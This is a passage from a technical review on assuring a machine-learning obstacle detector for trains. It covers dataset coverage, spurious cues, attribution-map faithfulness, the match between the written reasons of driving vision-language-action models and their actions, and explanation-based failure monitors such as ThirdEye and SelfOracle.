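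A coverage score does not measure attributes that nobody listed. The table for the train includes clothing but not skin colour, so a dataset could cover all 720 combinations and contain hardly any dark-skinned people. Schnitzer and colleagues cite evidence that standard detectors are significantly better at finding light-skinned pedestrians than dark-skinned ones.

*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes a check that helps with some omissions. Engineers can measure how much of the recorded driving fits the categories on their list, as well as how much of the operating domain the recordings cover. If many recordings fit no category, the list is too short. The check would find a deer on the track if the list mentioned only people, but it would miss the problem with skin colour because every image of a dark-skinned person fits the existing categories.

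Wrong labels are most harmful when they occur in the same conditions as the detector's mistakes. Suppose a test set shows 100 people in fog, and annotators overlook the ten who are hardest to see. The detector finds 81 of the 90 marked people and none of the other ten. The measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate is 19%. Checking a random sample of labels would uncover few of these errors if most images were clear, so developers need to check labels separately in each difficult condition, ideally against a laser scan or a record of where the people stood.

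Labelling rules can also introduce errors. RailSem19, the dataset that Sahu and Carlan used, labels vegetation, but according to *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026), it usually labels plants growing on the track as track. A network that learned to reproduce these labels would be poor at detecting an overgrown line.

Automatic labelling makes large datasets cheaper, but it can pass one model's errors on to another. In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, a large general-purpose model labelled the images used to train a smaller detector. In one foggy scene, the detector correctly left out a vehicle that the larger model had labelled but that was not there. Scenes like this are encouraging, but they do not show how often the detector repeats the larger model's errors.

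### Artificial fog and orange patches

The usual recipe for artificial fog mixes each pixel of a clear image with a uniform grey:

I = tJ + (1 − t)A, where t = e^(−βd)

J is the original brightness of the pixel, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. If β is 0.03 per metre, a person 100 metres away keeps e⁻³, or 5%, of the original contrast. The formula captures the main effect of fog but leaves out uneven patches, water on the windscreen and glare from the train's own headlights, so a detector could learn to handle fog simulated this way and still fail in real fog.

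Only a test on real images can show whether this has happened. For *SynRailObs*, Guo and Rambach (2025) built a dataset of artificial obstacles on railway tracks and tested models trained on it in real railway settings. They report consistent performance at different distances and in different conditions. This is good evidence that artificial images can be useful for railways, but the safe.trAIn project could not show that it had closed the gap between artificial and real images for its own detector. Developers most need simulation for the rarest cases, where they also have the fewest real images to check it against.

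Spurious cues can survive a seemingly sensible effort to balance the data. Suppose developers worry that a network relies on orange safety vests to detect people, so they collect 1,000 images with a person, half of them in vests, and 1,000 images of empty track. Every orange patch in the dataset still belongs to a person, so the network can still use orange as a reliable sign of a person and learn a weaker rule for people without vests. To remove the cue, developers also need orange objects, such as tarpaulins, to appear in images of empty track as often as vests appear in images of people.

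Developers also have to think of a cue such as the vest before they can balance the data for it. The National Academies state that developers can design training data to break a misleading correlation if they anticipate it. For example, if all the images with people came from a test centre and all the empty ones from the open line, a model could learn to use the colour of the gravel to predict whether a person is present. Balancing the data for weather, light, distance, posture and clothing would not remove that cue, and engineers would need another method, such as examining explanations, to discover it.

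### Changes after release

Coverage can also go out of date, for example if the railway issues yellow vests instead of orange ones or buys trains with the camera in a different position. Kroth and colleagues note that trucks and trams can carry their sensors higher than cars do, and that the different viewpoint may make software trained on car data less reliable.

Lanus and Freeman describe a measure that could reveal such changes. If T is the set of attribute pairs that occur in the new surroundings and S is the set in the training data, the share of new pairs is

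|T \ S| / |T|

If a month of operation contains 130 different pairs and 13 of them never appeared in training, the result is 10%. A railway can calculate this without knowing whether the detector's outputs were correct, but it has to tag the new images by attributes such as weather and posture. The measure would miss the yellow vests if the tags recorded only "safety vest". Once the railway finds new pairs, it can add images and retrain, but it then loses the test hours it has already accumulated.

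### Different detectors from the same data

Even a good dataset does not determine how the detector will behave. Training begins with random parameters, and many sets of final parameters can fit the same images equally well. Suppose everyone in the training and test images wears a vest. One network learns to recognise the shape of a person, another the vest, and both find 99% of the people in the test images. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two networks, but only the first will find a child in a grey coat. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification.

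In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on the same 12,424 images of clear daytime driving and tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and darkness. Detection scores fell by up to 62.9% at night, and some detectors were more robust than others. The least robust, DETR, kept 69% of its clear-weather score on average across the four conditions. The data alone therefore did not determine robustness. Because each detector had a different design and was trained from only one random starting point, the study does not measure how much two copies of the same design would differ. The images of bad weather also came from a separate dataset, so some of the loss may be due to different cameras and places.

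Minimum counts matter for test data too. The same study found that buses were the most sensitive to changes in conditions, but the foggy images contained only 23 buses, too few for a precise estimate.

A developer can reduce the problem by training several copies of a detector and testing each one in every listed condition. Groups of images on which the copies disagree are good candidates for labelling, because the labels can rule out some of the possible behaviours. Even when all the copies agree, they may share a mistake. Either way, the safety case needs tests of the specific copy installed on the train.

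### Evidence that would settle whether coverage predicts safety

The evidence that coverage predicts performance comes mostly from small studies. In an early study, *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody and Lanus (2022) used coverage to choose training sets of handwritten digits that led to robust performance. Lanus and Freeman report that a model trained to classify aerial images of planes in Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, while a model trained on the northern images did no worse on the southern ones. The northern images covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern images covered of the northern pairs. This fits the theory, but it is a single comparison, and the two regions may have differed in other ways.

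Lanus and Freeman also describe a stronger experiment. Researchers build a test set containing every combination of attribute values. They then train a new model from scratch, leaving out one combination and keeping everything else the same, including the number of images. If the model does worse on the missing combination than on the others, that combination matters. For aircraft in satellite images, resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both missed aircraft and false detections. Season affected only missed aircraft, and the camera's maximum angle affected neither. A railway that ran this experiment would know which rows of its table were worth the expense of covering.

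To learn whether coverage is related to safety in service, researchers would need to test such detectors outside the laboratory. They could train a few dozen detectors of the same design on datasets of equal size but different coverage, using several random starts for each dataset. Before the trial, they would record each detector's coverage and ordinary test score. The detectors would then process images on trains with human drivers, without controlling the brakes, while the researchers used laser scanners and human reviewers to determine who was near the track. If coverage helped predict which detectors missed more people, even after accounting for the ordinary test score, it would deserve some weight in a safety case.

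The experiment is feasible if the aim is to compare miss rates rather than prove a railway's final failure rate. Distinguishing a detector that misses 1% of people from one that misses 2% takes roughly 2,300 independent encounters, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All the detectors can process the same footage, so only one set of encounters is needed. But the footage would have to include enough people in fog and darkness, and people near the track in those conditions are rare in service for the same reason they were rare in the training data.

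## Do explanations show what the component relies on?

Engineers hope that explanations will reveal spurious cues that nobody thought of when choosing the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a network that had learned to detect hip fractures in X-ray images but relied on the type of scanner. If a hospital examines emergency patients on one type of scanner and outpatients on another, the scanner type predicts fractures quite well. Such a network would score well at that hospital but could fail at another. The train detector could rely on orange vests in the same way.

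*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews explanation methods for self-driving vehicles and identifies five uses for them: designing interpretable components, building simpler stand-in models, monitoring, informing users, and validation. For safety purposes, an explanation usually has to be faithful to what the component relies on.

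### From pixel gradients to written reasons

The simplest attribution map is a gradient map. If S(x) is the detector's score for "person" on image x, software computes for every pixel i

gᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Pixels with large values, positive or negative, appear bright on the map. These maps tend to look speckled, because the gradient can differ sharply between almost identical images. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the image n times and averaging the resulting maps:

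M(x) = (1/n) Σ g(x + εₖ), for k from 1 to n

Each εₖ is a fresh sample of noise from a normal distribution. Both methods describe only the effect of small changes. If the detector's score for a person is already close to the maximum, making the vest slightly less orange may hardly affect it. The vest then looks unimportant, even if removing it would make the detector miss the person.

Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, which contains many feature maps. Each feature map Aᵏ records how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the image. The software averages the gradient of the score over each feature map to get a weight αₖ, then combines the maps:

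L = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ)

The resulting heatmap is coarse. In the sign-language recogniser of *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the late layer is a 14 × 14 grid of cells that each cover 16 × 16 pixels, so the heatmap can locate a hand but not the edge of a finger. A person far down the track might fit inside one cell, and then the heatmap could not separate the person from the vest.

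SHAP scores features by their Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff fairly among the players. Suppose that an engineer hides the vest, the rest of the body or both, and records the detector's score:

| Visible to the detector | Score for "person" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Body only | 0.35 |
| Vest only | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.95 |

Revealing the vest first raises the score by 0.70, and revealing it after the body raises the score by 0.60, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.65. The body adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.05 to 0.95. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Someone must also choose what replaces the vest when it is hidden, because filling the gap with grey may give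 a different score from filling it with gravel.

A counterfactual explanation is an input that has been changed, ideally as little as possible, so that the output changes too. The image with the recoloured vest is one if the detector no longer detects the person.

A structural causal model is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with an equation for each effect. Engineers can use it to distinguish correlations from the effects of an intervention. Suppose the detector misses more people when the train's windscreen wipers are on, because rain makes people harder to see and also makes the driver switch on the wipers. The probability of a miss given that the wipers are on, P(miss | wipers on), is then higher than the probability of a miss if somebody switches them on whatever the weather, P(miss | do(wipers on)). Confusing the two could lead an engineer to recommend switching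 the wipers off, even though the rain causes the extra misses.

Finally, some recent driving models write their reasons in words. These vision-language-action models take in camera images, write something like "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and then produce a path for the car. A passenger needs no training to read such an explanation, but it may be untrue.

### Scrambled weights and planted cues

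In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. The scrambled network could not recognise anything, so a faithful map should have changed completely. Some maps barely changed, including those from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, which still outlined objects much as a simple edge detector would. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test.

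Later maps can also pass this test. In the sign-language study, the maps faded to a nearly uniform field after the researchers scrambled the network's last layers. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network's parameters, and the map may still highlight the wrong feature.

The 2022 experiment was a harder test because the researchers built networks whose faults they knew. Adebayo and colleagues had networks estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands, and added a hospital's tag as a cue to every image from one age group. In other versions the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images from the other groups. They classed the network as spurious if this switched more than 85% of its answers to the cue's group, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

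When an image contained the tag, the maps from spurious networks highlighted it, but the maps from normal networks often did too. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with a map that shows only the tag, the average scores of four map methods were between 0.65 and 0.81 for the spurious bone-age networks and between 0.46 and 0.61 for the normal ones. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background. The maps gave no clear warning if the engineer looked only at images without the cue. This is a serious limitation for the train. An engineer who suspects that the component relies on the vest will look at images of people in vests, but won't know which images to compare if it relies on something the engineer has never considered, such as the colour of the gravel.

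The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a planted cue and participants had not been warned, the median answer was 4 out of 5 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among warned participants, only those who saw scores for named concepts, including the cue itself, rejected it.

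### Removing what a map highlights

Newer tests of faithfulness change the image. In a deletion test, software removes the parts of the image that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall faster than when the software removes parts at random.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran this test on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in three ways, by painting them black, filling them with the darkest value in the scan, and making the network skip them. The scores below are areas under the confidence curve, so lower is better. Gradient attention rollout combines gradients with the network's attention weights, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM designed to be more faithful.

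| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the maps looked about as good as random order. The black was darker than anything in the scans, so the network probably reacted to the strange patches whatever they covered. When the network skipped the patches, the best maps clearly beat random order. The most faithful method depended on the test. Gradient attention rollout had a tiny lead with black patches, and Grad-CAM had one with patches set to the darkest value. The network was right only 57% of the time, and the ranking may not hold for train cameras. The problem with black patches probably applies there too, because a black rectangle on a person's chest is just as unnatural.

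An expert's judgment that an attribution map looks right does not replace this kind of test. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) tested maps for networks that label every pixel of an image, as safe.trAIn's track detector does. They found a trade-off between the maps' faithfulness and their stability under small disturbances, which nobody could have seen by looking at the maps. A large overlap between the track detector's map and the real track is reassuring, but engineers would have to remove the highlighted pixels to learn whether the detector had used them.

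### Written reasons and actual driving

Tests in 2026 found many mismatches between models' actions and the reasons the models themselves wrote for them. Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025) had argued in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* that generating the action and the reasons in the same pass eliminates potential mismatches.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the reasons four driving models gave, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", before the models planned their paths. They measured how far the path moved and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. In Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model, changing the meaning moved the path 14 to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, needed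 some text to be there, but its content made little difference. On the same scale, changing the meaning averaged only about 3% in these models, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler averaged about 16%.

They also compared the direction in each model's unedited reasons with the side on which its planned path ended:

| Model and test set | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
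| AutoVLA, DriveLM scenes | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA scenes | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA scenes | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA scenes | 71 of 155 |

Both Alpamayo models did about as well as chance. The measure may be unfair to them, since a car that swerves left around a truck and returns to its lane need not finish on the left. AutoVLA's reasons usually match its path, but rewriting them hardly affects the path. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's reasons does affect its path, although the car often ends up on the opposite side from the one the model stated. A safety engineer who checked only whether reasons and actions agreed would pass AutoVLA and wrongly conclude that its reasons produced its actions.

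In a further test, the researchers digitally removed the object that a model had given as the reason for its planned path. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always follow the new reasons.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, use a stricter definition, under which reasons are faithful only if the scene affects the action solely through them. Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must then make the car turn right. Faithful reasons must match the action, but a match is not sufficient, because a model can choose its path without using its reasons and still produce ones that match. In 200 samples from the Alpamayo family, they found that further training often improved the path even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model to keep its reasons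 consistent with both the scene and the action. It responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model when they edited unusual scenes, for instance by removing an obstacle. Developers can therefore strengthen the link between reasons and action, but consistency training cannot prove that the scene affects the action only through the reasons.

### A ranked list and a chain of causes

Even a faithful explanation can be the wrong kind of evidence. In June 2026, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, all of whom work for NVIDIA, published *Output Type Before Quality*, a scoring scheme that compares explanation methods with what safety publications require. They derived 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, and divided them among seven stages of a system's life. The four criteria for hazard identification are a directed chain from cause to effect, a measured effect size,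 control of confounders (such as the rain that makes wipers look harmful), and a list of triggering conditions.

For each criterion, they judged whether a method's type of output could in principle satisfy it, regardless of the quality of the implementation. The table below includes causal tracing, a method related to structural causal models.

| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
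| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A method earns two points for satisfying a criterion and one for partly satisfying it. At each stage, the advantage of causal methods is

Δ = (best causal score − best non-causal score) / maximum score

In hazard identification, the structural causal model scored all 8 points and counterfactuals, the best non-causal method, scored 3, so Δ is 62.5%. Δ is 50% for both data management and incident investigation. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that a stage needs a causal method if Δ is at least 30%, as it is in these three stages. Causal methods had no advantage in the other four.

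The train example shows why a ranked list is not enough for hazard analysis, which needs a causal chain such as fog → poor detection → clear track reported → no braking. SHAP might return "fog 0.40, distance 0.25, wipers 0.15", which doesn't show how these factors lead to the failure. The fog could be hiding the person or upsetting the camera's automatic exposure, and each problem needs a different repair. The list also doesn't show what would happen if somebody switched off the wipers. Better data would make the numbers more accurate but wouldn't add the missing causal links.

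Runtime monitoring is less demanding because an alarm only has to go off at the right time. Its three criteria are a signal that the vehicle can compute while driving, the ability to detect anomalies, and a safety indicator that stays up to date. If failures to detect people reliably coincide with running wipers, a train that slows down whenever its wipers are on will be safer, even though the wipers don't cause the failures. The structural causal model and written reasons tied at this stage, with 4 points out of 6. Experiments are needed to show whether alarms computed from attribution maps predict failures in practice.

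The scores depend heavily on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the four publications. They take "causal" evidence to mean evidence about interventions, and acknowledge that other readings would give causal methods less of an advantage. The clauses they cite for the chain require a safety analysis to identify errors, faults and insufficiencies. An engineer could plausibly meet that requirement by drawing the chain by hand, using SHAP only to suggest what belongs in it. They did the scoring themselves, and propose that outside raters repeat it. Changing any single score by one step would not alter their three verdicts, but a different reading of "causal" would change many scores at once.

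### Three disturbances out of seven

Priyadershi and colleagues also tried SHAP, a structural causal model and written reasons on one vision-language-action model. They took 1,996 real driving clips and disturbed them with brightness, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain or a covered sensor, at several severities. Including the undisturbed clips, they had 79,840 rows of data. They measured driving error by how far the planned path deviated.

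A plain comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips found an effect for all seven disturbances, but the fitted causal model connected only brightness, darkness and noise to driving error. An engineer who trusted the model's diagram would have concluded that rain, for example, did not matter. The software draws an arrow in the diagram only when a statistical test finds a dependence, here at a significance level of 1%. At 5% it also connected fog, but even at 10% it did not connect motion blur, rain or covered sensors. Each of these three was absent from at least 92% of the rows, and the test was not powerful enough to find their effects in such sparse data.

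The fitted model was also no use for diagnosis. The researchers tried to identify the disturbance from its effects further down the chain and were right 30.4% of the time. Always guessing the most common disturbance would have been right 30.8% of the time.

SHAP and the written reasons also missed many disturbances. Among the quarter of disturbed rows with the largest deviations, the written reasons changed in only 48.4%. When the path moved by more than a metre and the reasons stayed the same, SHAP ranked the active disturbance among its top five features 52.9% of the time. In one such case, the car was approaching a stop signal at low speed when a change in brightness shifted its path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model identified a symptom instead of the cause.

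The scheme gives a causal model full marks for having arrows between variables, even if the arrows are wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that a simple correlation can be more useful in practice for finding possible causes. For the train, it would be sensible to screen for them with correlations and then test each one by intervening, for instance by filming the same scene with and without rain.

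### Whether people catch more errors

An unfaithful explanation could still help people who supervise an AI system if it directs their attention to the right part of an image. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments on this. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards using an AI score, and about half of them also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. In the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays under the same two conditions.

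| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Factory workers: wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Radiologists: wrong AI outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faulty and faultless items. Heatmaps improved it in both groups, but the radiologists improved because they accepted more of the AI's correct outputs. They also overruled fewer of its wrong outputs, and catching those is a supervisor's main job. The accuracy figures imply that the AI made only five errors in each set of images, so neither result is much evidence about AI errors in general. The difference between the tasks may also matter, because a worker who sees a bright spot on a circuit board can check whether a part is missing, while a faint shadow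 on a lung remains ambiguous.

Larger studies in medicine are discouraging. In a randomised study of 457 US clinicians, deliberately biased AI predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians did not correct for the AI's bias even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted its reliance on irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

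*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged or used explanations. Clinicians generally liked heatmaps, but the better-designed studies rarely found that heatmaps made them more accurate. In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and SmoothGrad maps. Of the decisions they changed because of the maps, 31% became wrong. Explanations based on similar cases, or on evidence for and against a diagnosis, did better, perhaps because they make people compare alternatives, but most of those studies were small.

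A bad explanation can be worse than none. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people who saw maps unrelated to a classifier's decisions predicted those decisions less accurately than people who saw no maps. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites a study in which deliberately wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds.

Studies of explanations in self-driving cars have mostly measured how passengers feel. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, found that 232 participants in a simulated drive rated the car's driving lower when its explanations contained errors, although the driving was identical. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), passengers became more anxious as the car's perception errors increased, but no more eager to take over. Neither result suggests that explanations would prompt a supervisor to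 intervene at the right moment. A train detector processes ten images a second, which is too fast for a supervisor to act on its explanations, so people would mostly use them in reviews before release and after incidents.

### A test for safety use

An explanation method is good enough for such reviews if it helps people find dangerous cues they did not already suspect, without many false alarms. Engineers could test this by extending the planted-cue experiment to the train. They would train 60 copies of the detector and plant a different cue in each of 30, including subtle ones such as the colour of the gravel or a slight blur. Reviewers who did not know which copies had cues would examine all 60 with explanations, while a control group would have only the ordinary test results. By the 3/n rule, finding all 30 cues would show with 95% confidence that the reviewers miss at most 10% of cues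 of this kind. Clearing all 30 normal copies would show with the same confidence that they raise false alarms on at most 10% of normal copies.

The engineers would also have to test the method on the detector they meant to install, because a method that is faithful for one network may not be for another. For each of many scenes, they would record in advance what the explanation implies, such as "the detector will still find this person without the vest". An actor would then stand in the same place without the vest, which avoids the unnatural patches that spoil deletion tests. The dangerous mistake is an explanation that implies the detector does not rely on the vest when it does. If the explanation implied this in 300 independent scenes and the detector found the person without the vest every time, the engineers could be about 95% confident that the rate of such mistakes is at most 1%.

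However, once engineers have filmed those scenes, they know how the detector handles people without vests and no longer need the explanation. Explanations are most useful for cues that nobody thought to film, so the blind trial with planted cues is the more important of the two tests.

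## Can a monitor of explanations predict failures?

An explanation monitor is software that compares each new explanation, such as an attribution map, with a record of explanations from normal operation and raises an alarm if the new one looks unusual. It can check ten maps a second on a moving train, which is too fast for a person. Researchers have tested such monitors mostly on simulated or recorded driving. The monitors often gave a warning before a failure, but they also raised many false alarms, and simpler monitors that use no explanations sometimes did better.

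### From an explanation to an alarm

Engineers first run the AI component in conditions it handles well and store its explanations. They then choose a score that reduces each explanation to one number, such as the average brightness of an attribution map. Finally, they set the alarm threshold by deciding how many false alarms they will accept. If ε is the accepted share of false alarms and F(s) is the fraction of normal scores at or below s, the threshold is

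θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, give a worked example for SelfOracle, a monitor that scores camera images instead of explanations. They fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the scores from normal conditions and obtained a shape of 15 and a rate of 392. This gives an average score of about 0.038 and, with a 1% false alarm rate, a threshold of about 0.065. In operation, any score above the threshold triggers a fallback, such as slowing the train.

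A monitor that gives one verdict a second with a 5% false alarm rate (ε) will raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average, or 180 an hour. Getting down to one a day would require an ε of about 0.00001. Stocco and Calzana found that when they set ε below 0.01, SelfOracle caught hardly any failures.

Scoring each map separately is suited to sudden trouble, such as a bank of fog. Another kind of monitor checks whether the attribution falls on the object that the detector reports:

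share = Σ|gᵢ| inside the box / Σ|gᵢ| in the whole image

where gᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. A detector that recognised people by the colour of the gravel would get a low share and trigger an alarm. One that recognised them by their safety vests would get a high share, because the vest is inside the box. The check also can't be applied to a person whom the detector misses, because there is no box.

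A monitor can also track drift, meaning a gradual change in the average score over many cases. If normal scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and n new cases have mean m, engineers can calculate

z = (m − μ) / (σ/√n)

With 10,000 independent cases, a shift of 0.05σ in the mean gives z = 5, which is very unlikely to be chance, although no single case would look unusual. Such a shift could reveal that new vests or a new camera position had changed what the detector relies on, but too late to protect the next person on the track. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work, including a monitoring service from Amazon, suggesting that drift in attributions can track a model's performance.

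### Learning from known errors

*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang, 2019) describes an early attempt to predict one network's errors with another. The first network learned to steer a car from 54,000 images taken by one front camera. The second learned to predict the error in the first network's steering angle from an attribution map for each image. The researchers made the maps with a poorly trained version of the first network, because a very accurate one would have given the second network few errors to learn from.

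The researchers counted a steering error of more than five degrees as unsafe. When the steering wheel was turned by less than 30 degrees, the second network caught 42% of unsafe errors when trained on the maps, but only 18% when trained on the camera images. In the sharpest turns, it caught 68% with either input. The researchers called these results preliminary and reported no false-alarm rates. The detection rates mean little without them, because a monitor that always raised the alarm would catch every error. The method also needs a large collection of known errors, which are scarce for a detector good enough to use on a train.

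### ThirdEye's three scores

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built a monitor that needs only examples of normal driving. They tested it on DAVE-2, an NVIDIA network that converts a camera image into a steering angle. For each image, ThirdEye computes an attribution map with SmoothGrad, using 20 noisy copies of the image, and reduces the map to one of three scores. If hₜ(i) is value i of the map at time t, and the map has N values, the scores are:

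- average intensity, (1/N) Σ hₜ(i)
- change between frames, (1/N) Σ [hₜ(i) − hₜ₋₁(i)]
- reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the map and a copy made by an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers, here two, and then rebuilds the input from them. After training on normal maps, it rebuilds unusual ones badly. Stocco and colleagues expected the average intensity to be informative because the maps were bright along the lane edges in normal driving but more scattered before a failure. They expected rapid changes between frames to indicate uncertainty in the driving network.

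Unlike the first two scores, the reconstruction error depends on where the bright areas are, which is what an engineer looking at the map would check first. In the published formula for the change between frames, increases and decreases also cancel out, so the score would be zero if brightness moved from the road to a hedge and the total stayed the same.

### 349 failures in a simulator

Stocco and colleagues used Udacity's driving simulator, with the car at a constant 30 miles per hour, and counted leaving the road as a failure. They recorded 51 laps in rain, snow, fog or changing light, and another 20 in sunshine using damaged versions of the DAVE-2 network, with faults such as wrong labels in the training data or a badly chosen learning rate. They discarded versions that failed constantly. The laps contained 349 failures (the paper's introduction gives more than 350), and about two-thirds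 of these came from the damaged networks.

At its best, ThirdEye detected 98% of failures three seconds in advance. This configuration used the change between frames, took the highest score in each one-second window and allowed 5% false alarms in normal driving. Only 44% of its alarms in the test were correct. SelfOracle, tested in the same way, detected 75% of failures three seconds in advance, and 27% of its alarms were correct. When Stocco and colleagues averaged the scores in each window instead of taking the highest, ThirdEye's detection rate fell from 98% to 63%.

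ThirdEye can warn of a failure earlier than SelfOracle. In one case, a car driven by a damaged network in sunshine missed a right-hand bend and went straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose sharply a few seconds before the car left the road. SelfOracle's alarm came too late because it compares camera images with those from normal driving, and these images looked normal until the car had left the road.

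The 44% would be much lower in service, because failures would be much rarer. Suppose that one window in 10,000 precedes a failure, and that the monitor catches 98% of these windows and raises false alarms in 5% of the others. The probability that an alarm is correct is

(0.98 × 0.0001) / (0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.002

or about one in 500. A train that slowed down for every alarm would hardly ever reach full speed, and a human supervisor would soon stop paying attention.

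Three seconds may also be too short. At 30 miles per hour a car travels about 40 metres in that time, and Stocco and colleagues considered this enough to avoid leaving the road. A train that brakes from 100 kilometres an hour at 1 metre per second squared needs about 390 metres and 28 seconds to stop.

### The same laps, measured again

Two years later, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested ThirdEye and SelfOracle again on the same three sets of laps. Tonella and Stocco had helped to create both monitors. The study was mainly about uncertainty estimates, the best of which did better than either monitor. The laps came from different computers at different frame rates, so Grewal and colleagues measured each window in seconds instead of using a fixed 15 frames. They also used the threshold that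 worked best for each monitor, which for SelfOracle meant accepting 1% false alarms instead of 5%.

The table gives the share of failures caught, followed by the share of alarms that were correct. Each figure is an average over warning times of one, two and three seconds.

| Cause of failure | ThirdEye, 2022 | SelfOracle, 2022 | ThirdEye, 2024 | SelfOracle, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and darkness | 100%, 30% | 87%, 23% | 94%, 19% | 95%, 72% |
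| Milder weather | 96%, 34% | 98%, 23% | 75%, 12% | 84%, 44% |
| Damaged network | 100%, 69% | 74%, 48% | 95%, 43% | 57%, 65% |
| Average | 99%, 44% | 86%, 31% | 88%, 24% | 79%, 60% |

Both studies scored the monitors with the formula 10PR / (9P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of failures caught. This score penalises missed failures more than false alarms. ThirdEye scored 85% and SelfOracle 57% in the 2022 study, but in the 2024 study ThirdEye scored 66% and SelfOracle 75%. Changing how the researchers defined windows and set thresholds was thus enough to reverse the ranking.

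ThirdEye stayed ahead of the image-based monitor only on the damaged networks. This is a real advantage, since a monitor that uses only camera images has little chance of detecting a badly trained network on a clear day. But a railway would test its detector on clear days before release and would probably reject one that failed as often as these networks did. After release, fog and other unfamiliar conditions are likely to cause a larger share of the failures, and the image-based monitor did better in those conditions.

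### Monitors for newer driving models

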